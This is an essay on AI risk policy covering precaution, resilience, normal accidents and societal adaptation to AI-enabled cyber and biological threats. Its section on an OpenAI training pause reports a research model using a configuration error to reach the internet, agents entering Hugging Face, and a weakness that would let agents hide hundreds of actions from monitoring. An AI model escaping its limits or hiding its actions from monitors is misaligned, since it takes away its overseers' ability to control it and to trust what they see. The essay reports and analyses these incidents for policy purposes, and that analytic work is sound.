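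Their point about scepticism doesn't depend on infinite costs. Greater uncertainty about a dangerous technology makes extreme outcomes more likely, though people who distrust predictions about it often conclude that there is less reason to worry. Suppose possible levels of damage follow a bell curve, and ruin lies three standard deviations above the average. The chance of reaching it is about 0.13%. If the standard deviation is 50% larger and the average stays the same, ruin is two standard deviations away, and its chance rises to about 2.3%. Doubts about AI forecasts are therefore a reason for more caution, unless they also lower the expected damage.

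### The value of waiting

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued that when one choice is irreversible and people may soon learn more, keeping the other choices open has a value of its own. This is a reason for caution even for people who care only about average results.

Suppose a company can publish a model's weights now or in a year. There is an 80% chance that the model is harmless, in which case publishing it is worth 10, and a 20% chance that it enables an attack, in which case publishing it causes a net loss of 30. The expected value of publishing now is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, compared with 0 for never publishing.

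Now suppose that waiting a year reduces the benefit from 10 to 8 but reveals whether the model is dangerous. The company will publish only if the model is harmless, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, over three times as much as publishing now. If the company learned nothing by waiting, publishing after a year would be worth only 0.4, less than publishing now. The difference of 6 is the value of being able to learn before committing, which economists call quasi-option value.

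Even imperfect information can justify waiting. If tests during the year would catch half of all dangerous models without rejecting any harmless ones, waiting would be worth 3.4. In this example, waiting is worthwhile as long as the tests catch more than about 27% of dangerous models. A pause with no plan for learning anything is much harder to justify.

Delay can also cause permanent losses, since someone who dies during the year can't benefit from a treatment that arrives after it. If waiting provides perfect information, it stops being worthwhile in this example once it reduces the benefit by more than 7.5 of its 10 units. Waiting also achieves little if a competitor is about to publish an equivalent model, because the company then gives up the benefit without preventing the harm. People learn some things about a model only by using it, as the makers of AI Dungeon did, so the company may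 learn more from a small, closely monitored release that it can withdraw than from waiting.

### The proactionary principle

The philosopher Max More's proactionary principle treats people's freedom to innovate as highly valuable, perhaps even critical, to humanity. It places the burden of proof on those who propose restrictions. Under the principle, they should consider a restriction's drawbacks, including the opportunities it would destroy, and judge the risks by the available science instead of popular fears. Restrictions should also be proportionate to the likelihood and size of the harm. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky similarly argued that societies become safer through trial and error.

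More observes that people neither expected nor properly understood the most useful inventions when they first appeared. This is a good point about AI, whose benefits can be as hard to foresee as its harms. A regulator who lists every possible misuse of a model but only its known benefits will underestimate the benefits lost by restricting it. More also demands that people count both benefits and harms, which avoids the one-sidedness that Sunstein criticises.

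More and Steel both want proportionate measures, so they disagree mainly about who has to prove what. More puts the burden of proof on those who want a restriction. That works well for harms that start small, such as email fraud, where the first thousand fraudulent emails provide evidence for a restriction and most of the victims can recover. But if the first clear proof would be a pandemic, it would come too late. More's approach also requires outsiders to prove that a system is dangerous when the developer has most of the evidence.

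### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

AI companies have sometimes restricted their own work as a precaution. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run. In September it stopped training its most capable models because, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI said it had contained the incident.

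Training resumed on 1 October. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the pause at 11 days, which would mean it began around 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September. If both are right, OpenAI took more than two weeks to pause training, but a mistake in one of the dates seems more likely.

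OpenAI's pause was precautionary because the company had no evidence of serious damage. But it was an easy case for precaution, since there was strong evidence that a safeguard had failed. A company that stops after its model has escaped its limits might not stop in response to a worrying forecast or an ambiguous test result, the kind of evidence people are likely to have before a new type of disaster.

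OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. The work also helped people outside the company by uncovering a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool in widely used web software, that could have let attackers run their own code on other people's computers. Brotli's developers had corrected the cause in February without realising it was a security problem, but hadn't released a new version. They have since done so.

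OpenAI ended the pause after tightening its security and blocking internet access while training its most advanced models. This kind of remedy fits Steel's efficiency requirement because it removes a specific danger and sacrifices less than stopping altogether would. It works only if the barrier holds, and OpenAI's barrier failed in July.

On 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research reported that a trial review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

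OpenAI decided for itself when to stop training and what evidence was good enough to resume it. The Wingspread Statement calls for an open and democratic process that includes the people an activity might affect. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity involving its agents. Under the Wingspread standard, those organisations would have had a say in whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough for training to resume.

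## What resilience means and how it is measured

Precautions can fail, as OpenAI's barrier did in July 2026. Resilience concerns whether hospitals, banks and power grids keep working after such a failure, how soon they recover, and whether the next failure does less damage. Researchers use the word in more than one sense, and a policy that improves resilience in one sense can reduce it in another.

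### Returning to the old state or absorbing change

The ecologist C. S. Holling drew the main distinction in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973), between a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a disturbance and its ability to absorb change and persist. In 1996 he named these "engineering resilience" and "ecological resilience". A system has high engineering resilience if it returns quickly to its old state, and high ecological resilience if it can absorb a large disturbance before it turns into a different kind of system.

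One of Holling's examples was the spruce budworm, a caterpillar that periodically kills huge numbers of fir trees in eastern Canada. The forest is never stable for long, but the outbreaks stop the firs from crowding out spruce and birch, so the mixed forest survives. Spraying insecticide protected the timber industry for a while, but it left a larger area of forest vulnerable to the next outbreak.

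A hospital could make a similar mistake with AI. If it can restore a failed scheduling system within minutes, it has high engineering resilience. But its staff may then never practise running the wards without the system, and a failure that lasts a week could close the hospital.

Bengio and colleagues combine both senses by defining resilience as the ability of societal systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. For a hospital facing cyberattacks, resisting means making an attack less likely or less severe. Absorbing an attack means keeping the emergency department open while computers are down, and recovering means restoring normal service. Adapting means changing the hospital so that a similar attack would do less damage.

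This definition includes robustness, the ability to keep working unchanged despite a disturbance. A sea wall makes a town robust against waves up to a certain height. Against higher waves, the town's resilience also depends on its drains, boats and emergency shelters. Resilience also requires more than endurance. A hospital that cancels most operations to stay open for a year after an attack has endured, but its patients still lack the care they need.

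### Wildavsky's argument for resilience

Aaron Wildavsky, who thought that societies become safer through trial and error, made the classic case for resilience in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted it with anticipation, which means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage. His argument has three premises:

1. People cannot foresee most of the dangers that a new technology will bring.
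2. Trial and error reveals those dangers, along with benefits that nobody expected.
3. General resources, such as wealth, knowledge and the ability to organise, help against whatever danger appears.

Wildavsky concluded that societies should rely mainly on resilience, because much of what they spent on anticipation would be wasted on dangers that never arrived. Anticipation could also prevent people from discovering things that would make them safer. He gave the example of jogging, which slightly raises the risk of a heart attack during the run but lowers it overall.

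The premise about foresight is only partly true of AI, because people foresaw AI-written phishing but not the route OpenAI's agents took into Hugging Face. Trial and error works only if people notice and understand an error while it is still small, which OpenAI failed to do with its agents' message board. The society must also survive the error to learn from it.

General resources also have limits, because a country can't always turn money into what it needs in time. *Are we ready?*, a November 2026 review of British preparedness by the House of Lords National Resilience Committee, reports that the country's last antibiotics factory closed in 2025. Britain can afford to build another, but couldn't build it quickly enough once an epidemic had begun.

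General preparation can prevent more damage than specific defences when there are many possible dangers and a government can't tell which are most likely. Suppose a government can afford defences against ten specific dangers, each of which would prevent 90% of the damage from that danger. For the same money, it could make general preparations that prevent 40% of the damage from any danger. If exactly one of 20 equally likely and equally damaging dangers will occur, the specific defences prevent 45% of the damage on average, slightly more than the general preparations. If there are 50 possible dangers, the specific defences prevent only 18%. They would prevent more than this if some dangers were more likely than others and the government knew which ten were most likely.

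Wildavsky preferred anticipation when people could reliably predict a danger and knew what to do about it, and leaned towards resilience when either condition was missing. A hospital can confidently expect criminals to try to lock its files, and it knows that offline copies will let it restore them, so it should make the copies now. For a type of attack that nobody has described, it can only keep spare staff, money and equipment ready.

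### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however good their safety devices are, because they combine two properties. A system has complex interactions if its parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. It is tightly coupled if one event quickly leads to the next, with little spare time or capacity for anyone to step in.

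Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. It appeared closed to the operators because a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. They thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. Each fault was manageable alone, but the combination misled the operators.

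Both properties have to be present. A university has many complex interactions, but its staff usually have weeks to sort out a mistake. A dam can fail very quickly, but engineers understand how its parts affect one another. A nuclear plant has both properties, so its operators may have only minutes to understand a problem nobody has seen before.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for RAND, Jackson (2026) applies Perrow's theory to AI agents. Many of the systems that firms want to put agents into are already complex and tightly coupled. Agents can behave unpredictably and act faster than people can follow, so Jackson thinks governments should assume that normal accidents involving AI are inevitable.

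He also imagines a future in which such accidents are frequent, but Perrow's theory doesn't establish that they would be. Perrow called accidents "normal" because they result from how a system is built, not because they happen often. Todd La Porte and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which run for long periods with very few serious accidents despite being complex and tightly coupled. Their staff prevent accidents by training constantly, checking one another's work, and reporting mistakes openly. An organisation that uses AI to replace its experienced staff would lose some of these protections.

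If many organisations depend on the same few AI models, both of Perrow's problems get worse. A fault in a shared model could disrupt both a hospital and the local ambulance service, even though the two may seem separate. Pendleton and colleagues note that AI and infrastructure depend on each other. AI is becoming essential to managing the power grid, and the data centres that run AI need electricity and water. A power cut could therefore disable an AI system that engineers need to restore the power.

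Sharing a model also tightens coupling, because a bad update can reach all its users at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted banks, airlines, police and telecommunications in Australia. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) reports losses of more than A$1 billion. The cause was ordinary security software, but a widely used AI model could fail in the same way.

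Suppose ten hospitals each use an AI system that has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, and the region can cope as long as no more than two systems are down. If the failures are independent, the chance of three or more on the same day is about 0.011%. If all ten hospitals use one model and it fails for everyone at once, the chance is 1%, nearly 90 times as high. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, so a regulator who examined each hospital separately would miss the difference. However, the provider of a shared model can repair all ten systems together.

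AI may also be least useful in the crises that such failures cause. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) argues that AI systems can handle the kinds of uncertainty represented in their training data but struggle when failures spread in ways the data didn't cover. It recommends limiting AI's autonomy in critical infrastructure and having people oversee it more closely where the consequences of failure are more severe.

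### Measuring lost service

Engineers can measure some of this after a disruption. In 2003, Michel Bruneau and colleagues proposed a measure for earthquakes that adds up the service people lose until it returns to normal:

*L* = ∫ (1 − *Q*(*t*)) d*t*

Here *Q*(*t*) is the service available at time *t* as a fraction of the normal level, and *L* is the total loss. If time is in days, *L* is in service-days, and one service-day is a complete loss of service for one day.

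Suppose a cyberattack reduces a hospital's capacity by 20% for ten days. The loss is 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 service-days. Another attack reduces capacity by 80% for two days, a loss of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 service-days. By this measure, the longer attack is worse.

But the hospital may need at least half its capacity to keep the emergency department open. In that case, the shorter attack closes the department for two days, while the longer one only delays less urgent treatment. Counting only the shortfall below 50% gives a loss of (0.5 − 0.2) × 2 = 0.6 service-days for the shorter attack and zero for the longer one, which reverses the ranking. Planners therefore need to know the minimum capacity each essential service needs to work.

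Measuring resilience in service-days also favors a quick return to the old state, even when that state left the system vulnerable. Suppose the hospital restores its old computers after the two-day attack, and the same attack succeeds every year for five years, for a total loss of 8.0 service-days. If it had instead spent four days at 20% capacity rebuilding its network securely, and this had stopped the later attacks, it would have lost only 3.2. Someone who measured only the first attack would think the rebuilding had made the hospital less resilient.

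Measuring each service separately can hide its dependence on others. Bengio and colleagues describe how New York's airports resumed operations fairly quickly after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but flights remained delayed because airline staff couldn't get to work by road or rail.

### The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework

Lost service is hard to estimate for a kind of AI attack that hasn't happened yet. Gandhi and colleagues instead propose measuring a country's existing strengths and weaknesses. Their framework uses three groups of indicators, which they tried out on Australia with public data:

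| Group | What it covers | Example from Australia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerability | Background conditions that make harm more likely or worse | 30.5% of businesses with at least ten employees experienced cyber incidents, compared with an OECD average of 19.5% |
| Coping capacity | Resources for responding to a shock and recovering from it in the short term | 1.8 million software developers used GitHub, a site for sharing code |
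| Adaptive capacity | Policies that reduce risk over the medium and long term | 15% of government bodies met the required security practices in 2024 |

Gandhi and colleagues looked at cyberattacks and at chemical and biological attacks. They considered including loss of control, but found that researchers hadn't yet defined it well enough to assess a society's capacity to deal with it.

Some of the indicators are weak substitutes for what they are meant to measure. The number of GitHub users stands in for the number of security professionals, but most people who can write code can't rebuild a hospital's network. Broad rankings can mislead too. An international cybersecurity index put Australia in its top group in a year when only 15% of Australian government bodies met the required practices.

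The 2019 Global Health Security Index, the source of many of the framework's biological indicators, ranked the United States first and Britain second in the world for preparedness. Both then had high death tolls in the Covid-19 pandemic. Differences in the ages of populations and in how countries counted deaths complicate the comparison, but a high score clearly didn't guarantee a good response.

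Gandhi and colleagues didn't give Australia an overall score. They had no comparable figures for other countries and no agreed standard of adequate resilience, so they couldn't say whether the country was ready. They did find specific gaps. For example, Australia didn't require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Finding such gaps may be the framework's most practical use, since a government can fix them without knowing exactly how its country ranks.

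A developer could also use the results before releasing a model. If a model had some hacking ability, for example, the developer might set stricter safeguards for countries with weak cyber defences. This would help only while the developer controlled access to the model.

### How prepared societies are

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described efforts to build resilience to AI as "uneven and largely untested". Some methods from cybersecurity are fairly mature, but tools for detecting AI-generated content are at an early stage. There is little concrete evidence that most measures work against AI-related harm.

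Spending on resilience is also small compared with spending on AI. The UK AI Security Institute offered up to £4 million in grants for projects to protect societal systems, while private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but for a range of causes that includes technical work on resilience. A pledge also doesn't show how much money has reached hospitals or water companies.

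The House of Lords committee reviewed British preparedness for emergencies of every kind, including cyberattacks and malicious uses of AI. It found that existing plans mostly deal with one emergency at a time, not several that occur together or trigger one another. The committee's chair, Baroness Coussins, says in The National's *UK national emergency planning 'out of date, underfunded and untested'* (2026) that a cyberattack could cause a power cut, which could stop transport and then leave shops without food. Nine retailers account for about 94.5% of the food sold through British supermarkets.

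The committee wants supply chains to move from "just-in-time" to "just-in-case", which in Perrow's terms would loosen the coupling. A shop with a week's stock has time to find another supplier if a delivery fails. But holding stock costs money even when there is no emergency, so a company that competes on price has a reason to keep as little as possible.

Britain has dozens of committees, strategies and plans for resilience, but the House of Lords committee found that most don't connect with one another. It recommends a Cabinet minister with sole responsibility for resilience, and a legal duty on companies and public services to run regular stress tests. UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) adds that these tests should cover several sectors together, which could reveal dependencies that separate tests would miss.

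New laws may not arrive soon. Martin (2026) reports in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that the government has spent more than five years developing its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The committee thinks even this bill falls short of the security standards Britain needs.

In December 2026, Pendleton and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about critical infrastructure in the United States. They are particularly worried about dependence on a handful of companies. They argue that operators can still build in protections fairly cheaply, but that changing course will become much harder once AI is part of how the systems work.

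These reviews give good reasons to doubt that Britain and the United States are ready for a large AI-related disruption, but they don't measure how much damage one would do. The House of Lords committee estimates that recovering from cyberattacks costs Britain £14.7 billion a year, but that figure covers all cyberattacks, and better preparation would prevent only part of the cost.

### Who pays for resilience

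Resilience can shift the cost of a dangerous technology onto the people it harms. A developer earns money from a model, while a small business that loses its files to an AI-assisted attack pays for the recovery. A government that responds by telling small businesses to become more resilient makes them responsible for a danger they did not create.

*Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience*, published by RAND (2026), argues that resilience, the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover, should be the central goal of AI policy. Its reasoning is that experts disagree strongly about how fast AI will progress and what it will do, and resilience is useful in many possible futures. The paper contrasts this with waiting to see what happens, which leaves institutions no stronger when a shock arrives.

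Jackson adds that resilience can give a country a competitive advantage. Suppose one country adopts advanced AI immediately and gains 100 units a year from it, but loses 40 to accidents and misuse. Another starts two years later and also gains 100 units a year, but loses only 10 because it manages the risks better. Six years after the first country started, each has a net gain of 360 units, and the second then moves ahead.

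But Jackson sets aside who within a country gains and who loses. If a company gains $10 million from an AI system that costs 1,000 families $6,000 each, the country is $4 million better off, but the families are $6 million worse off. Even if the company could prevent the harm for $2 million, it would have little financial reason to do so unless someone made it pay for the families' losses. Bengio and colleagues identify this as a general problem, because AI developers bear only part of the harm they risk causing.

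Many technology experts also reject the idea that resilience is mainly up to individuals. *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the Age of AI* reports a 2026 canvass of 386 experts by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. About 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and in society's main systems within ten years, and 45% thought people would be only "a little" or "not at all" resilient to such a change. Most said individual "grit" and adapting after the fact would not be enough, and wanted institutions to take the lead.

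The experts weren't a representative sample, so the percentages don't show what experts in general believe or how resilient people will be. The experts' reasons matter more than the percentages. One essay from the Imagining the Digital Future Center argues that people who lack the capacity to question or refuse AI become dependent on it rather than adapting to it, especially where they have no alternative. For example, a patient whose hospital books appointments only through an AI system can't become more resilient by trying harder.

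The objection is therefore strongest against policies that leave protection to individuals. A government can instead pay for protection through taxes, or make developers liable for the damage their systems do. Liability would give the company in the example a reason to spend the $2 million. Liability works less well when a stranger has altered an open-weight model and used it in an attack, because it is often unclear who should be liable, and the attacker may be impossible to find.

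## How societies adapt to a dangerous capability before and after it spreads

People can make an AI-assisted attack harder to carry out and less damaging even when nobody can find the attacker or decide which company should pay. How much this helps depends largely on whether they finish preparing before the capability spreads.

### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into three kinds, based on when it acts. Avoidance makes harmful use of a capability harder or more costly. Defence makes that use less likely to succeed, or limits the initial harm. Remedy reduces the damage that follows.

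Election manipulation is one example. Someone uses AI to fake a recording of a candidate, or to send voters convincing messages with the wrong polling date. The initial harm is that voters come to believe something false. The impact is an election result that doesn't reflect what voters want, and perhaps unrest if many people stop trusting elections.

As an avoidance measure, a government can make election interference a crime, within the limits of free speech. Prosecution happens after the crime, but it counts as avoidance because the threat of it discourages people beforehand. Social media companies can also require proof that each new account belongs to a human, which makes it harder to spread a fake through thousands of automated accounts. This is more useful than the threat of prosecution against a foreign intelligence officer who will never stand trial.

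Defence includes tools that detect AI-made content so that platforms can label or remove it, and campaigns that teach voters to be sceptical. These campaigns could backfire, because if people come to think that any recording might be fake, a politician can dismiss a genuine one. This effect is known as the "liar's dividend". Content provenance, a record of a photo or video's origin and edits, gives voters a reason to believe genuine material.

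When an election may have been manipulated, impartial investigators can establish what happened, and in extreme cases a government can repeat the vote. Parts of Germany, India and Serbia have rerun elections, and Malawi repeated its whole presidential election in 2020. But Berlin repeated part of Germany's 2021 federal election only in 2024, when much of the parliament's term had passed. Bernardi and colleagues urge caution about reruns. A losing party could allege manipulation simply to get another chance.

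The three kinds of adaptation can reinforce one another, because expected damage is a product:

expected damage = chance of an attempt × chance that it succeeds × damage if it succeeds

Suppose there is a 40% chance that someone tries to manipulate an election, a 50% chance that the attempt works, and damage of 100 units if it does. The expected damage is 20 units. If avoidance halves the chance of an attempt, defence halves the chance that it works, and remedy halves the damage, the expected damage falls to 2.5 units, even though no single measure is very effective. The reduction may be smaller in practice, because someone who can't use one platform may move to another with weaker defences.

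Bernardi and colleagues do not claim that any of these election measures works. They use the measures to show how the framework helps people think of options. Finding out which options are worth having requires a further process.

### The adaptation cycle

That process is a cycle of three steps:

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks from advanced AI.
2. Identify possible responses and assess them.
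3. Carry out the suitable ones and measure how well they work.

The cycle starts with a threat model, an account of how a particular AI system could lead to damage. Some of the information for it is available before anyone trains the system, such as reports of how much computing power a developer plans to use. More comes from tests before release, then from data on who uses the system and for what, and finally from reports of incidents. DARPA, the US military's research agency, acted on early information of this kind when it funded work on protecting infrastructure, because it expected AI tools that find software flaws to spread.

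In the second step, people may have to invent the response. Airbags didn't exist when cars first became dangerous. People also need to compare what each option costs and how much useful activity it would prevent, using models, controlled trials or natural experiments. For example, an employer could test anti-phishing training by sending harmless phishing emails to trained and untrained staff and comparing how many click.

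The third step can fail even when everyone who has studied the problem agrees on the answer, as happened for decades with smoking. The right people may not know about the measure, the responsible institution may lack money and staff, or several countries may have to act together. AI adds to these difficulties because it changes quickly and often contributes to harm indirectly, so officials may struggle to tell whether a measure worked. If one round of the cycle takes 18 months and attackers change models every six, officials will end up measuring attacks that criminals no longer use.

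### The adaptation buffer

How many rounds a society can complete depends on what Toner calls the adaptation buffer. She introduces it as the gap between the most advanced models and widely available ones, but then starts it earlier, when people can clearly forecast the capability. The second version is more useful to planners, since they can begin work on a forecast:

buffer = date of wide availability − date of a clear forecast

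Suppose experts forecast today that AI will be able to break into a common type of water-treatment controller. A frontier model reaches this ability in 3 months, and an openly available model matches it 4 months later, so water companies have a buffer of 7 months. If they need 12 months to replace or protect their controllers, they will finish 5 months late.

Three changes could reduce this shortfall. Here each of them saves two months:

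| Change | Buffer | Time defence needs | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7 months | 12 months | 5 months |
| Experts make the forecast two months earlier | 9 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| Developers delay open release by two months | 9 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| Water companies work two months faster | 7 months | 10 months | 3 months |
| All three | 11 months | 10 months | None, with a month to spare |

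A month gained through an earlier forecast, a delayed release or faster defence is worth the same, but some of these are much harder to achieve. An earlier forecast takes little effort, but it is more likely to be wrong and helps only if someone acts on it. If the water companies wait for a frontier model to demonstrate the attack, they lose 3 months and finish 8 months late. A delayed release works only if every developer with an equivalent model joins in. Faster defence depends only on the water companies, and it remains useful even if the forecast date is wrong.

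The shortfall also exaggerates the danger if protection arrives gradually. Suppose 100 water companies finish their protections at an even rate over 12 months. When the capability becomes widely available after 7 months, about 42 are still exposed, and that number falls to zero over the next 5 months. The total is about 104 company-months of exposure, compared with 500 if all the companies stayed exposed until the last day. Two extra months of buffer would cut the shortfall by 40%, from 5 months to 3, but would cut total exposure by 64%, to about 38 company-months. Protecting the companies that serve the most people first would reduce the harm further.

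Toner favours earlier forecasts as well as short delays. She welcomes AI companies' trials of how much their models help people make biological weapons, because the trials improve forecasts.

She doesn't promise that the buffer will be long enough. Several threats could arrive within a few years, along with economic or geopolitical turmoil. A team of engineers that has to deal with two 12-month problems in turn will need 24 months, even if both buffers opened on the same day.

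### How long the open-weight lag is

Much of the buffer in the example is the open-weight lag, the time an openly available model takes to match the best closed one. The second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, put this lag at less than a year on prominent tests. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute that publicly available capabilities were at most a few months behind the frontier. With a lag of 11 months, the water companies would have a 14-month buffer and finish 2 months early, but with a lag of 2 months, they would have a 5-month buffer and finish 7 months late.

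These estimates describe models' general abilities, and the lag in hacking or biology could be shorter or longer. A capability can also become widely available before an open-weight model catches up. Kapoor and Narayanan count access through companies' paid services as well as open weights, and criminals can use those services if they get around the safeguards. Stealing a model's weights would remove the lag.

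Toner also mentions that someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Defenders would then have no buffer unless somebody had forecast the technique. Such a discovery is plausible, given that OpenAI nearly tripled a model's score on a set of puzzle games by changing two settings in the software around it.

Different attackers also get access at different times. Soon after a developer publishes a large model, a state or a rich criminal group can run it on rented servers. Toner notes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster may run on a gaming chip in a laptop a couple of years later. States don't always wait to build their own models. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Russian hackers have been adapting and retraining open-source models. A power company that expects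 attacks from a foreign state should therefore plan for a shorter buffer than a shop that worries about amateurs.

### Cyber defence in 2026

Software security has had more warning than most fields. In an earlier assessment that looked ahead to 2027, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that AI would almost certainly make cyberattacks more frequent and more intense. It also predicted a divide between systems that kept pace and a large number that didn't. The warning was accurate but too general to help a hospital, for example, decide which of its machines to replace.

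The warnings became more specific in 2026. The NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026) told organisations to get ready for a flood of software patches to fix decades of neglected flaws. In June, the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in an alert about AI's effects on cyberattack and defence that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

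Developers have since begun finding and patching software vulnerabilities in large numbers. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in October alone. Big technology companies now fix hundreds in a single update. A British government project called DROMOS used frontier AI to search the government's own code. Its pilot found hundreds of potential issues, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. Late in October, researchers using AI found two critical flaws in a programming language that Folha de Pernambuco's *Chefe da NCSC do Reino Unido afirma que o país enfrentará ataques* describes as essential to 70% of the world's websites. In theory, an attacker could have used them to take over a web server without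 a password.

AI is helping developers find and correct software flaws, but a patch protects an organisation only once someone has installed it. The industry body techUK says in *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026) that even hackers linked to foreign states often got in through flaws that already had patches. Suppose a hospital's staff can test and install 50 patches a month, and suppliers begin sending 200. After six months, 900 patches would be waiting, or 600 if the hospital had doubled its staff at the start. The hospital could install the most urgent patches first or automate the work, but some old machines can't take patches at all.

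For this reason, the NCSC doesn't think finding and manually patching every flaw can keep up with AI. It wants manufacturers to design products so that whole classes of flaw can't occur. This would be a better solution, but it would mostly protect people who buy new equipment. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026) notes that energy companies still run systems that weren't designed to connect to the internet.

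AI companies have also tried to help defenders, for example through Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's cybersecurity grants. Kapoor and Narayanan call these efforts important but insufficient on their own, because schools, hospitals, power grids and small public bodies often lack the capacity to defend themselves. For example, a school gains little from learning about new flaws if it has no one to fix them.

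In its annual review for the 12 months to the end of August, NCSC (2026) considers it highly likely that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks. So far, attackers have mostly used AI to do familiar things, and none of the AI use that the agency saw in real attacks made a new class of attack possible. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began through phishing, a remote-access service, a flaw in a public-facing application, or misuse of a valid account.

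Officials had also not yet seen attackers' exploitation of flaws increase as fast as discoveries had. Defenders may be making good use of the buffer, attackers may not have caught up, or some intrusions may have gone unnoticed. The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, expects the calm to end soon and says there is a real prospect of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. He is also campaigning for organisations to spend more on security, and NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving them exposed.

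Britain's incident counts can't yet settle the matter. The review lists 1,831 reports of attacks, of which 337 needed the agency's support and 80 were nationally significant. But The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) quotes Horne as saying in April that there were four nationally significant incidents a week, and that the rate had been fairly steady since October. That would make more than 100 in about half a year. The two figures probably use different definitions. To measure whether its defences work, as the adaptation cycle requires, a country needs to count the same thing every time.

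The British government has announced £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, an automated national defence system, and £70 million for a centre that will look for vulnerabilities. A £2.4 million fund gives small and medium-sized firms 75% off a basic security certificate. The programmes do different jobs, but most of this money goes to national systems rather than to the small organisations that are furthest behind.

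### Why biology moves at a different pace

A developer can send a software patch to millions of computers within hours. With a new disease, scientists have to develop a vaccine and test it on people, factories have to produce it, and health workers have to administer it. Better AI may speed up vaccine design, but researchers still have to wait to see whether trial participants fall ill.

Attackers are slower too, because they need materials, specialised equipment and the practical skill that laboratory workers learn by doing, which Kapoor and Narayanan call tacit know-how. The wide release of a model that provides instructions for making a pathogen therefore doesn't necessarily make an attack possible the next day. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to use these obstacles now by screening orders for synthetic DNA more thoroughly and tracking access to dangerous materials.

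Screening could stop an attack before anyone falls ill, and it doesn't require a medical breakthrough. But it depends on nearly every supplier taking part. If nine out of ten companies refuse a suspicious order, the buyer can go to the tenth. Some countries, including Australia, have not required companies to screen at all.

If someone does release a pathogen and infections double every five days, a monitoring system that raises the alarm 20 days sooner does so when there are one-sixteenth as many cases. An earlier alarm saves lives only if people can act on it, so Toner also suggests stockpiling protective equipment and building vaccine factories that can expand quickly. Her list includes a universal flu vaccine and antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, which scientists could develop before knowing what the next pathogen will be. She says she is no expert in biosecurity and means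 the list as a sketch.

Toner thought in 2025 that people could already clearly foresee models that would help novices make known pathogens. By her definition, the buffer for that capability has been under way since then. Building a factory or developing a universal vaccine may take far longer than the few months it takes open-weight models to catch up, so in biology the time to adapt has to come mainly from earlier forecasts and the difficulty of the laboratory work.

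### Defensive acceleration and the offence-defence balance

Defensive acceleration means speeding up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers. The programmer Vitalik Buterin argued for it in a 2023 essay, which Bernardi and colleagues cite when they recommend that governments encourage companies to build defensive AI. A few companies usually have the best models before everyone else has an equivalent. If those models find and fix flaws faster than older, widely available models can exploit them, defenders gain an advantage.

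Whether societies adapt to a dangerous capability depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether the capability helps attackers or defenders more. Kapoor and Narayanan point to internet worms, programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves. Worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Companies responded by improving their browsers and operating systems, testing software automatically, installing patches more reliably and paying outsiders to report flaws, and nobody restricted access to computers.

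Automated tools that search for flaws were an important part of this. They have been "superhuman" for years, in that they work on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders benefited more because they could examine their own systems more deeply than outsiders could. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful and that government action might have reduced the harm. This history is good evidence that a society can adapt to a capability after it has spread, at least when the damage is mostly financial.

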